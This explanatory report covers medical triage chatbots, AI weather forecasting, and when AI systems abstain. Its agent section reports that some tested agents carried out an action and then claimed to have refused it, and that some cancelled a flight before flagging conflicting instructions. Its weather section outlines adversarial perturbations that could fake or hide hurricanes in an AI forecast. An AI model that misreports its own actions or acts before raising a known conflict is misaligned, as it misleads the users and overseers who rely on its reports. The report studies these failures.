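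In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. The 64 answers came from four descriptions of two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, so the percentage is less general than it sounds. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health never understated the urgency.

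Missing test results do not explain the errors. ChatGPT Health sent the DKA patient to the emergency department all 16 times when it had only the symptoms. When it also had laboratory results that pointed to a mild case, it failed to do so 5 times out of 16. But for people who could safely stay at home, test results cut unnecessary referrals to a doctor from 95% to 34%.

Irrelevant remarks also affected the advice. When two neighbouring levels of urgency were both reasonable, adding a remark such as a friend's view that it was nothing serious raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and nearly all shifts after a remark stayed within the range doctors considered acceptable. ChatGPT Health was therefore sensitive to other people's opinions, but this is weak evidence that the sensitivity put anyone in danger.

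The handling of suicidal thoughts is more worrying. One patient described such thoughts and named a method. A banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms, but in none when it also contained normal blood results. The message included the decisive fact both times, but the blood results, which had no bearing on the danger, seem to have kept the banner from appearing.

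Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the 52% may come from the format of the test. The original test required a letter from A to D and did not allow clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro's team ran one variant of each of the 60 descriptions through six models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and varied the wording and the required form of answer. On the four emergency descriptions, the share of answers rated not urgent enough depended heavily on the format.

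| Description | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | 21% | 50% |

Every free-text answer counted as an error in the bottom right cell recommended care soon, typically the same day. For DKA, the models usually told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or they couldn't check them. The two language models that scored the answers were instructed to ignore such "if" clauses, and they often recorded this advice as seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Across all 60 descriptions, 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and the test ended before the patient could do so.

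The asthma label is also in dispute. The three physicians who set the original labels agreed closely, but the physician who audited the replication did not think this patient needed to go to the emergency department. If that physician is right, most of the 33 errors should not have been counted.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and because each format produced new answers, some of the differences may reflect different advice as well as different scoring. Still, 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general. Conditional advice isn't necessarily safe either. Someone with DKA who has no glucose meter and wants to sleep has to read the condition in the advice, understand it and act on it that night.

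### Newer models and fairer comparisons

AI companies replace models faster than researchers can publish studies of them. Bean and colleagues' participants used models from 2024, and Gourabathina and colleagues' four models are of similar age, so neither study tested the chatbots available in late 2026. More recent tests are partly favourable. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored 150 answers from each of three newer models to patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. The rates were higher for high-risk questions, at 8%, 16% and 22%.

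Tools for professionals may do better still. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system for physicians erred on the side of caution. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o assigned children the same urgency as physicians did in 76.1% of cases, compared with 53.1% for nurses and 47.0% for Grok 3. In such settings a trained person usually chooses what the model receives, which removes much of the problem of incomplete or badly worded descriptions from frightened patients.

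Critics also object that the test cases are artificial, which could bias the results either way. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their tidy descriptions made the task easier, since real people under-report symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask real people follow-up questions, which the test did not allow. The July 2026 runs with the simulated patient suggest that follow-up questions help only if the model asks about the right thing. The models found out about a long car journey every time the patient had calf pain, a possible sign of a blood clot, but they usually missed the diabetes.

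A chatbot can be useful without matching a doctor if it helps people more than what they would otherwise do. Bean and colleagues' trial is valuable because it made this comparison. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the NHS's. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users did, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. A web search was therefore at least as good as the models of 2024, but that may not hold for a current model or where people have no reliable public health website. The trial had no group that went without help, so it cannot show whether a chatbot is better than nothing.

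### What a stronger model could fix

Sensitivity to style should be the easiest failure to correct. All the medical facts are in the message, so a better model could give the same advice whether or not the patient uses capital letters. Developers can easily test for this by sending the same case in many forms. But they should not train a model to ignore style entirely, because suddenly garbled typing may signal confusion, which is on the clinician's list of questions for the DKA patient.

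Facts that the patient leaves out are a harder problem. No model can tell from a message about vomiting that the sender injects insulin, just as no software can recover a temperature that a broken thermometer did not measure. But a model can ask, and a stronger model should choose better questions (researchers also test outside medicine whether models notice missing information). Asking helps only if the patient is still reading and knows the answer. Many people first learn that they have diabetes when they develop DKA, so they would need a glucose test rather than a question about insulin.

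The failure that depends least on the model's medical knowledge is people not following good advice. In Bean and colleagues' trial, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of final answers named one, so users passed on about half of what they were offered. If perfect interviewing raised the 69% to 100% and users still passed on half, about 50% of final answers would name a relevant condition. That would only bring chatbot users roughly level with the control group, who used a search engine and named a relevant condition in no more than about 48% of answers, based on the trial's reported odds.

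A stronger model might also raise the share of its correct suggestions that users keep, by suggesting fewer wrong conditions and putting the most urgent advice first. Greater medical skill could help more with choosing the right level of care, since the 2024 models got it wrong in 44% of cases even with the full scenario. Another trial with human participants would be needed to test whether people would act on the better advice, because the simulated patients in this one poorly predicted what real people did.

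## AI weather forecasts: dependence on the observing network

An AI weather model starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state and predicts how it will change, using patterns learned from decades of past weather. The US National Hurricane Center began using such models in its daily work in 2025. One of them, from Google DeepMind, predicted the paths of that year's Atlantic storms more accurately than any single physics-based model in the centre's comparison.

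AI and physics-based weather models both need current observations from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations. An AI model also learns from past observations, so it could be unreliable for a storm stronger than any in its training data.

### From observations to a forecast

Satellites supply nearly 90% of the data that weather centres use, according to *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025). The rest comes from stations, buoys, balloons, aircraft and ships. Satellites in polar orbit scan the whole Earth about every 12 hours. But a forecasting model needs temperature, wind, pressure and other values at every point of a global grid, including the many points where no instrument took a reading.

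Data assimilation fills in this grid by merging the new observations with a short forecast made a few hours earlier. The result is the starting state. For a single temperature, the merging amounts to a weighted average:

x = (f/σ_f² + y/σ_y²) / (1/σ_f² + 1/σ_y²),

where f is the earlier forecast, y is the observation, and σ_f and σ_y are their typical errors. Suppose the earlier forecast gives 20 °C with a typical error of 1 degree, and a station measures 23 °C with a typical error of 2 degrees. The starting state is then 20.6 °C. If the station fails, it is 20 °C.

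When an observation is missing, an earlier forecast fills the gap, so the starting state has no empty cell and the new forecast still runs. If the gap lasts for days, the starting state in that area relies more and more on previous forecasts.

A physics-based model then solves the equations of fluid motion and heat to step the starting state forward. An AI model uses a trained network M instead:

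x(t + Δt) = M(x(t), θ).

FourCastNet, an early AI model, forecasts six hours at a time, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. Because each step starts from the output of the previous one, an error in the starting state carries through all of them. Many newer models also produce an ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty.

The parameters θ come from training, mostly on ERA5, a reanalysis that reconstructs past weather by combining old observations with a physics-based model. Physics therefore enters an AI forecast through the training data and, usually, the starting state. FourCastNet was trained on data from 1979 to 2015 (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*). Once trained, such models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones.

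### The record in 2025 and 2026

In *Forecast Verification Report*, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of the same Atlantic storms in 2025. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and actual positions of a storm's centre. ECMWF is the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and the GFS is the US weather service's main global model.

| Forecast | 1 day ahead | 2 days | 3 days | 5 days |
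|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 49 km | 77 km | 123 km | 321 km |
| Hurricane Center's official forecast | 58 km | 91 km | 151 km | 312 km |
| ECMWF (physics) | 70 km | 121 km | 190 km | 323 km |
| GFS (physics) | 85 km | 146 km | 238 km | 671 km |

DeepMind's lead over ECMWF almost disappears at five days, but the five-day comparison covers only 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, the lead was still large at five days, at 162 km against ECMWF's 252 km. The comparison leaves out the season's first storms, which came before DeepMind's forecasts were available.

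The clearest case was Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025. According to slides from NOAA, the US weather agency, the official forecast four days before landfall was only 20 km off, and DeepMind's model was at least as accurate as the official forecasts over the storm's life. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reports that the model gave forecasters the confidence to issue unusually aggressive early forecasts. The US Global Forecast System (GFS) kept predicting a turn out to sea that never happened, and its five-day error averaged more than 800 km, according to Gizmodo's *This AI Aced Hurricane Season in 2025. Here's What That Means*.

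Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that DeepMind's model was again the most accurate for storm tracks through early September 2026. A full week before Hurricane Isaias formed, the model also indicated that it could, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). But Isaias was the only Atlantic hurricane of 2026, compared with ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific (WPTV, *Atlantic hurricane season ends with one hurricane*, 2026), so the Atlantic evidence for that year is thin.

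The Hurricane Center also uses AI models from ECMWF and the US weather service, but DeepMind's record is little guide to how well they perform. ECMWF's AI model showed promise in 2025, but the 2026 figures in *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, 2026) include neither it nor ECMWF's physics-based model. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) warns against treating AI models as interchangeable.

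A storm's wind strength is harder to predict than its position. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared FGN, the type of model behind DeepMind's hurricane forecasts, and Google's older GenCast with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. FGN gave a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble to the storm's actual position for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, and GenCast did so for 78%. Both AI models tended to underestimate peak winds, while ECMWF's ensemble came closer. ERA5, on which both models were first trained, also underestimates these winds. The researchers suspect that it still influenced the models after Google trained them further on ECMWF's operational starting states.

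This seems to conflict with the Hurricane Center's figures, in which DeepMind's model was the best individual model for wind strength in the Atlantic. The center shifts late-arriving forecasts to match a storm's observed position and strength before using them. This would remove some of a constant bias, which may explain part of the difference.

### When observations go missing

Researchers can find out how much an instrument matters by running a model with and without the instrument's data. *OMG-HD* (2024) tested an AI model for short-range forecasts with between 5% and 50% of its input stations hidden at random. The model still beat a physics-based US model, except on temperature and wind in the first two hours and from the ninth hour to the twelfth. This suggests that the model can tolerate random losses, but real losses are rarely random, and a hurricane or a power cut can disable a whole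 region's stations at once.

A better model can also depend more on particular instruments. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) compares two versions of an AI assimilation system, one trained on real satellite data and the other on both real and simulated data. The second version lost much more accuracy when tested without data from two microwave instruments and measurements from navigation-satellite signals, presumably because it had learned to extract more from them.

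Results from one AI model may not apply to another. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted the same temperature data into four models. Aurora and Prithvi WxC responded most strongly and GraphCast least. A weather centre that wants to know how a failed satellite would affect its forecasts therefore has to test the model it uses.

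Some evidence suggests that balloon data still improve forecasts from physics-based models. NOAA ran the GFS with and without data from the balloon company WindBorne. According to slides by Hutchinson that present the company's work, the data reduced errors in a standard measure of upper-air pressure patterns by 1–3% at four to seven days, and storm-track errors by up to 18% at five and a half days. WindBorne has an interest in showing that its data help.

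Cangialosi and colleagues also found that official hurricane forecasts were more accurate when US coastal watches or warnings were in force. They credit the extra observations made then, such as those from aircraft that fly into the storm. This is plausible, but stronger storms also tend to have smaller track errors, so storm strength could explain part of the difference.

By late March 2025, after the US government dismissed hundreds of NOAA workers, the weather service had reduced or ended weather balloon launches at 11 sites, according to Gulf Today's *Balloon launches cut worries US weather forecasters* (2025). In April, an official notice by Hopkins (2025), *Temporary Reduction of Radiosonde Observations, from Selected Sites, Effective April 17, 2025*, said that staff shortages or other priorities could lead to more reductions. Mass (2025), in *Will Fewer Balloon Weather Observations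 Mean Reduced Forecast Skill?*, put the total loss at about 10% of launches.

Mass expected the launch cuts to have a very small effect because balloons now supply only a small part of the data. Scientists quoted in ABC News' *Experts say US weather forecasts will worsen as DOGE cuts balloon launches* expected worse forecasts, noting that the affected sites were in the north, near the jet stream, which moves weather systems. The Eyewall's *Weather balloon launch cuts* adds that balloon readings help calibrate satellite data. Losing a balloon can therefore also remove a check on the instruments meant to replace it. These views are compatible, because a loss that barely changes the average forecast could still matter on a day when a storm develops near a site that launched no balloon.

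The effect of the balloon cuts on forecasts is hard to measure. A forecaster at NOAA's Storm Prediction Center told Bridge Michigan that the only way to know would be to have the missing data. Official hurricane track forecasts in 2025 were more accurate than the average of the previous five years, so the cuts did not severely damage forecasting, but the forecasts might have been even better with the balloons. A weather centre could estimate the loss by removing the same sites' readings from an earlier year's data and rerunning that year's forecasts.

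### Small changes that alter a forecast

Missing data usually makes a forecast somewhat less accurate, but deliberate changes can do more harm. Imgrund and colleagues found that tiny, carefully calculated changes to GenCast's starting state could produce false forecasts of extreme wind, heat or rain. They tested forecasts for 100 densely populated places in 2022, altering the starting state two days before each target date. With the largest changes they allowed, 0.25% of the typical error in a short forecast, predicted wind speeds rose by an average of 30.7 metres per second, an increase almost equal to the minimum wind speed of a hurricane.

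Attacks could also hide real disasters. In a rerun of Hurricane Katrina (2005), the altered forecast no longer showed the storm making landfall near New Orleans. A statistical test that assumed perfect knowledge of the normal errors would have detected at most about 3% of the attacks.

An attacker using this method would need a full copy of the forecasting model, although developers have published many leading ones. The attacker would also have to control data from a source such as a polar-orbiting satellite and keep manipulating it while the weather centre issues new forecasts. Imgrund and colleagues consider this beyond typical cybercriminals but possible for a state.

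The experiment also skipped a difficult step by altering the finished starting state directly. A real attacker could only alter observations, which data assimilation then merges with other data. The researchers tried to allow for this by keeping the changes small. They describe the changes as affecting less than 0.1% of the measurements, but they limited only the size of the changes, which could be spread over the whole globe. Someone who tampered with a few ground stations would have much less influence.

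Imgrund and colleagues tested only GenCast, so the results do not show that AI models are more vulnerable than physics-based ones. Small differences can also matter without an attacker. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They found changes that made it strike the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. Accidental errors are unlikely to form such an effective pattern, which is one reason ordinary forecasts work despite imperfect data.

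One possible defence is to run a physics-based model whenever an AI model predicts extreme weather. This could expose a hurricane invented by an attack, but forecasters would not run the check if an attack had hidden a real one. Running both models for every forecast solves that problem. Imgrund and colleagues object that a disagreement would not show which forecast was wrong, since AI models sometimes predict extremes earlier than physics-based models. A disagreement would still give forecasters a reason to examine the observations.

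### Storms without precedent

Sun and colleagues tested whether the AI model FourCastNet can predict storms stronger than any in its training data. They removed every moment from the data when a tropical storm's central pressure was below 988 hectopascals (the lower the pressure, the stronger the storm). This removed nearly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another with a random quarter removed but all the strong storms kept. They tested each version on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

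The two versions trained on strong storms predicted the new ones fairly well, though they generally underestimated their strength. The version trained without strong storms failed to predict them. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all forecasts from the first two versions showed pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. Every forecast from the version trained without strong storms first showed Lee weakening, and kept its pressure above 980 hectopascals for all five days. That version effectively predicted a moderate Category 3 storm instead of a devastating one, with no sign that the forecast was wrong.

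Ordinary quality checks would have missed this failure, because the failed version was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weak storms and even the tracks of strong storms.

When the researchers removed strong storms in only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic from the training data, the model could still predict some strong storms in that ocean, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in the other. A model may therefore be able to predict an event that is unprecedented in one region if it has trained on similar events elsewhere. Strong storms outside the tropics did not help, even though their pressures were just as low, because they draw their energy from a different process.

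DeepMind's success with Melissa does not refute this experiment, because reanalysis data contain other Category 5 hurricanes. But the experiment covers only one early model and one kind of weather. Sun and colleagues expect similar limits in other AI models because these learn in much the same way, but this has not been tested. They suggest adding strong artificial storms from physics-based models to the training data, and Hakim and Agrawal propose using their altered hurricanes for the same purpose.

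### What physics-based models share

AI and physics-based weather models need the same observations from satellites and balloons, so this dependence is not in itself a reason to prefer physics-based models. If a satellite fails or sends wrong data, the error enters a starting state that both kinds of model may use. If both use it, agreement between their forecasts is weak evidence that the observations are right.

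The difference comes mainly from the training data. A physics-based model applies the same equations to a storm of record strength as to a weak one, so it does not need an earlier example. It can still forecast badly, as the GFS's errors on Melissa show, but its failures do not depend in the same way on whether a similar storm occurred after 1979.

AI models may also produce combinations of values that break physical laws. Near the centres of strong cyclones, FourCastNet's winds did not balance its pressures as they should, whether or not its training had included such storms. Newer models seem better. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN and GenCast reproduced the link between wind and pressure in ECMWF's data once the researchers had adjusted for the winds being too weak.

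Most AI weather models also depend on physics-based systems continuing to run. If an AI model takes its starting state from ECMWF and ECMWF's data assimilation stops, the model has no current starting state to forecast from. It is therefore a poor fallback for that kind of failure, however little computing power it needs.

### Forecasting directly from observations

Some newer AI models assimilate raw observations themselves, which could save time and remove the need for a starting state from a physics-based system. WindBorne's WeatherMesh assimilates observations and produces a ten-day forecast in as little as five minutes, according to company slides by Burg.

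AI forecasting systems that use raw observations are often still partly dependent on ECMWF. WeatherMesh was trained on ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis, and its assimilation updates an ECMWF starting state with newer observations. Google's *WeatherNext 3* (2026) also combines raw observations with ECMWF data. If ECMWF's service stopped for an hour, WeatherMesh could presumably continue from its own last state. In a longer outage, its forecasts would depend on how well its assimilation kept errors from building up.

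Models that read observations directly also place more responsibility on their developers. Weather centres already check whether readings are plausible and consistent with nearby readings, and a new system needs its own checks. Imgrund and colleagues warn that such models could make manipulation easier, because an attacker could calculate the effect of changing each observation without accounting for a separate assimilation system.

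AI weather models could make gaps in their observations easier to see. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) describes a model that separates uncertainty caused by observations from uncertainty caused by the model itself. If this works as intended, losing a satellite should increase only the uncertainty from observations, and forecasters could see that missing data was the problem.

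### Lead time and evacuation

The Hurricane Center issues watches about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds or storm surge, and warnings 36 hours before. The gain from AI is large compared with these lead times. In the Atlantic in 2025, DeepMind's average error three days ahead (123 km) was about the same as ECMWF's two days ahead (121 km), so the gain was about a day. The gain over the official forecast, which already combined many models with human judgement, was about nine hours at that range.

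An extra day of forecast accuracy matters most in places that take long to evacuate. If strong winds reach a coast 12 hours before the centre of the storm, a town that needs 36 hours to evacuate has to decide 48 hours before the centre arrives, and a city that needs 60 hours has to decide 72 hours before. Two-thirds of recent official Atlantic forecasts were within 115 km of the storm's actual position at 48 hours and within 176 km at 72 hours. If officials evacuate everyone within those distances of the predicted landfall, the order covers 230 km of coast at 48 hours and 352 km at 72 hours. If a better model made three-day forecasts as accurate as today's two-day ones, the 72-hour order could cover 122 km less coast.

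Officials also need forecasts that don't change direction every few hours. Dan Brown of the Hurricane Center told The Straits Times that individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists decide which ones to trust and how to blend them. WeatherNext 3's developers tell users to rely on official warnings to protect life and property.

Hurricane forecasting allows more time to notice errors than most decisions in earlier sections. The centre issues a new forecast every six hours, which gives twelve updates between five days and two days before landfall. Each update uses fresh observations, so a false reading that affects one forecast may be gone from the next.

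New observations did not correct the version of FourCastNet trained without strong storms. It predicted weakening even when Sun and colleagues started it from a storm that was already strong. Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. If a storm strengthened that much one day before landfall, and every earlier forecast had shown a weaker storm, a town that needs 36 hours to evacuate would learn of the danger too late.

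## Whether a system can recognise bad input

The hurricane model trained without strong storms predicted weakening and gave no sign that anything was wrong. A warning would have let forecasters turn to another model. A system that can abstain can give such a warning by refusing to answer or handing over to a person.

Whether a system can recognise bad input depends on the fault. Software can easily detect an empty field. It can also detect that two inputs contradict each other, although language models tested in 2026 often continued anyway. It cannot detect a false record that looks normal and agrees with everything else it receives.

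### Answering only above a threshold

In selective prediction, a model answers only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains. Two numbers describe the result:

coverage = answered cases / all cases

error among answered cases = wrong answers / answered cases.

Suppose a model assesses 100 patients and would be wrong about 15 of them if it had to answer every time.

| Model's confidence | Patients | Wrong answers |
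|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 60 | 3 |
| 70% to 90% | 25 | 5 |
| Below 70% | 15 | 7 |

A threshold of 70% lowers coverage from 100% to 85% and lowers the error rate among answered cases from 15% to 9.4% (8 of 85). A threshold of 90% lowers coverage to 60% and the error rate to 5%, but it also sends 40 patients to a doctor, including 28 the model would have been right about.

A confidence threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to come with low confidence. A model calculates its confidence from the same input as its answer, so one fault can distort both. If a pulse oximeter reads 92% for a patient whose true oxygen saturation is 88%, the model can be wrong about the patient and still highly confident.

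### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

A model that reports 90% confidence is not necessarily right 90% of the time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds a range to a model's output and guarantees how often the range will contain the truth. For a model that predicts the temperature of a runway, it works like this:

1. The developer collects mornings that the model did not train on and for which someone measured the true temperature. Suppose there are 99 of them.
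2. The developer calculates the size of the model's error on each morning and sorts the errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a 90% guarantee, the developer takes the error at position (99 + 1) × 0.9, which is the 90th. Suppose it is 1.5 degrees.
4. On each new morning, the system reports its prediction plus or minus 1.5 degrees.

The guarantee is

P(the range contains the true value) ≥ 1 − α,

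where α is the error rate that the developer accepts, here 10%. The proof is short. If the new morning resembles the 99 calibration mornings, its error is equally likely to take any position among the 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Nothing in this argument requires the model to be good, but a bad model will have a very wide range.

For a model that chooses between answers, the method produces a set of answers. If the set contains both "ice" and "no ice", the model cannot determine which is right, and the system can hand the decision to the controller.

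The 90% is an average over all mornings, so results can be poor on a minority of them. If the range contains the true temperature on 95% of ordinary mornings but only 45% of icy ones, and one morning in ten is icy, the average is still 90%.

The larger problem is the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases, which statisticians call exchangeability. Distribution shift violates this assumption. Suppose a sensor fault makes every prediction 2 degrees too warm. The system still reports the same range of ±1.5 degrees and the same 90%, but if its errors used to follow a normal distribution around zero, the range now contains the true temperature on only about 29% of mornings.

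The developer can recalibrate, but only with measured outcomes from the new conditions. A 90% guarantee requires at least 9 outcomes, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99. Those outcomes do not exist yet in the first hours of a blizzard or the first days of a pandemic, so the guarantee does not hold during that time.

### Questions that language models should not answer

A language model's input is free text, so missing information does not show up as an empty field. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still decline to answer when information they need is missing. In one example, a vet has prescribed a dog 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight.

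AbstentionBench draws on 20 datasets and includes more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others omit a necessary fact, are unclear about what the user wants or concern events after the model's training. The mathematics and science questions are ordinary exam questions with the information before the final sentence removed. The datasets also contain answerable questions, to test whether a model abstains too often. A second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it was right for 88% of a sample that people checked.

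The 20 models, released in 2024 and early 2025, did almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer, but on a set of medical questions they almost never abstained when they should have. Larger versions of Meta's Llama model were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. On outdated questions, the models that gave more correct answers tended to abstain less.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves their results in mathematics and science. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the models they were built from, and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics, where the reasoning models often invented facts missing from the questions. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar pattern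 across six model families.

The likely reason is that developers often train reasoning models by rewarding only correct answers. A guess with a 5% chance of being right then gets an average reward of 0.05, while "I don't know" gets 0. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward c, between 0 and 1, for abstaining. If p is the chance of a correct answer, answering has a higher average reward than abstaining only when p > c. The model thus learns its own confidence threshold for answering.

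On problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of problems, while correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Since at most 20.9% of answers were correct before, the cautious model must have abstained on at least 73% of the problems, and at least a third of the answers it did give were wrong. The problems were also complete, so the model had to judge its own ability rather than find a fault in the input.

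Models often detect that a question lacks necessary facts but answer it anyway. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, read the intermediate steps of a reasoning model after training it on questions with missing facts. The model noted the gap in these steps in 77.8% of cases but abstained from answering in only 63.6%. When the researchers trained models to state first whether a question was answerable, and to stop if it was not, the models abstained in nearly every case where they detected a gap, though undetected gaps remained a problem.

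### Agents, robots and old archives in 2026

An agent is a language model that can act through software tools, for example by sending an email or moving money. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which makes one safe to carry out and the other unsafe. A model gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so a model that always refuses scores zero and one that acts at random scores at most 25%.

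Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 59.4% and GPT-5.5 52.5%. Across all 17 models, the average score was about 56% when a critical tool failed, 51% when the instruction left out a necessary detail and 28% when two pieces of evidence conflicted. The models therefore seem to handle a visible disruption better than contradictory data.

In one case of conflicting records, the user wanted a briefing based on the approved 2024 version of a policy document. The file's own data listed the version as 2024, but the official registry listed it as 2025. The agent should have stopped and asked. In tasks where the problem emerged only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the decisive information.

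Some agents reported the problem too late. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent should have abstained, it carried out the action and then claimed to have refused. A test that checked only the final message would have counted many of these as successes.

Stale knowledge needs a different test, because the questions must be about something real that the model's information does not cover. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used the video game Minecraft, whose developers keep adding items. It gave 27 models a March 2025 archive of the game's wiki and asked about features documented later, such as copper horse armour. Because the armour was not in the archive, one model replied that it did not exist and therefore gave no protection, when it actually gives 4 points.

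A single search of the archive made models more likely to abstain in 38 of 40 setups, presumably because the passages it returned visibly lacked the answer. But allowing up to two more searches made them less likely to abstain in 30 of the 40, and barely improved accuracy on the answerable questions. More searching in an outdated archive adds related material but not the missing fact. Neither larger nor newer models abstained significantly more often.

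*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) paired photographs with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as given, such as a request for a rubber duck when the scene contains none. The best model abstained on 39.0% of them. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model made for robots, abstained on 16.5%, but better prompts raised this to 93.6%, so part of the weakness is easy to correct. However, all these instructions call for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%.

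All three tests are artificial, and developers have released newer models since. Liu and colleagues found that newer Claude and Gemini models were better at abstaining than older ones, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at completing tasks but worse at abstaining. A hospital or an airport therefore can't assume that an upgrade will make its system better at abstaining.

### Filling gaps in casualty assessments

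A system can also estimate missing input. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for robots that assess injured people after an attack or disaster. The researchers tested it in the DARPA Triage Challenge, a competition held by a US military research agency. Robots had up to 30 minutes to find and assess volunteers and mannequins with simulated injuries, without touching them.

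Separate AI models, most of them using cameras, each look for one sign, such as severe bleeding or closed eyes. A Bayesian network combines their results. It consists of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a table of probabilities for each variable given its causes. Multiplied together, these give the probability of any complete description of a casualty:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | causes of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | causes of Xₙ).

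Because no suitable training data existed, three specialists in emergency medicine supplied the rules, and engineers turned them into numbers. For example, they set the probability that a person with a head wound has closed eyes at 0.7.

If one of the models returns nothing, the network adds up the probabilities of all the values that the missing sign could have. Suppose a robot sees that a casualty's eyes are closed but cannot see the head properly. Suppose also that 20% of casualties have a head wound, and that 10% of those without one have closed eyes. The probability of a head wound is then

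(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 64%,

and the system reports a wound that no camera has seen.

Signals can also conflict. One model may report an amputation while another, misled by small movements, reports normal motor responses. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same tests, says that the network resolves such contradictions by applying the medical rules. Its ability to do so was limited because the vision models, which came from separate teams, did not report their confidence. The network therefore treated every label as certain and could not give doubtful ones less weight.

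The network greatly improved the team's results, and the team finished fourth of eleven.

| | Vision models alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the first scenario (of 132) | 25 | 61 |
| Points in the second scenario (of 108) | 16 | 45 |
| Signs assessed (of 180) | 55 | 171 |
| Correct assessments | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong assessments | 30 | 75 |

Coverage rose from 31% to 95%, and the error among answered cases fell from 55% to 44%. For every sign, the number of correct assessments rose by no more than the number of gaps filled, so filling gaps could explain the whole improvement even if resolving conflicts contributed nothing.

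The number of wrong assessments also rose, from 30 to 75. This matters if a medic would check a blank field but trust a filled one. For severe bleeding, the gain clearly outweighed the loss, with six more correct assessments and one more wrong one. For the casualties' eyes, movement and speech, however, 34 of the 57 assessments were wrong. The network calculates a probability for every sign, so it could report the strong estimates and leave the weak ones blank, but 20 casualties are too few to set a reliable threshold.

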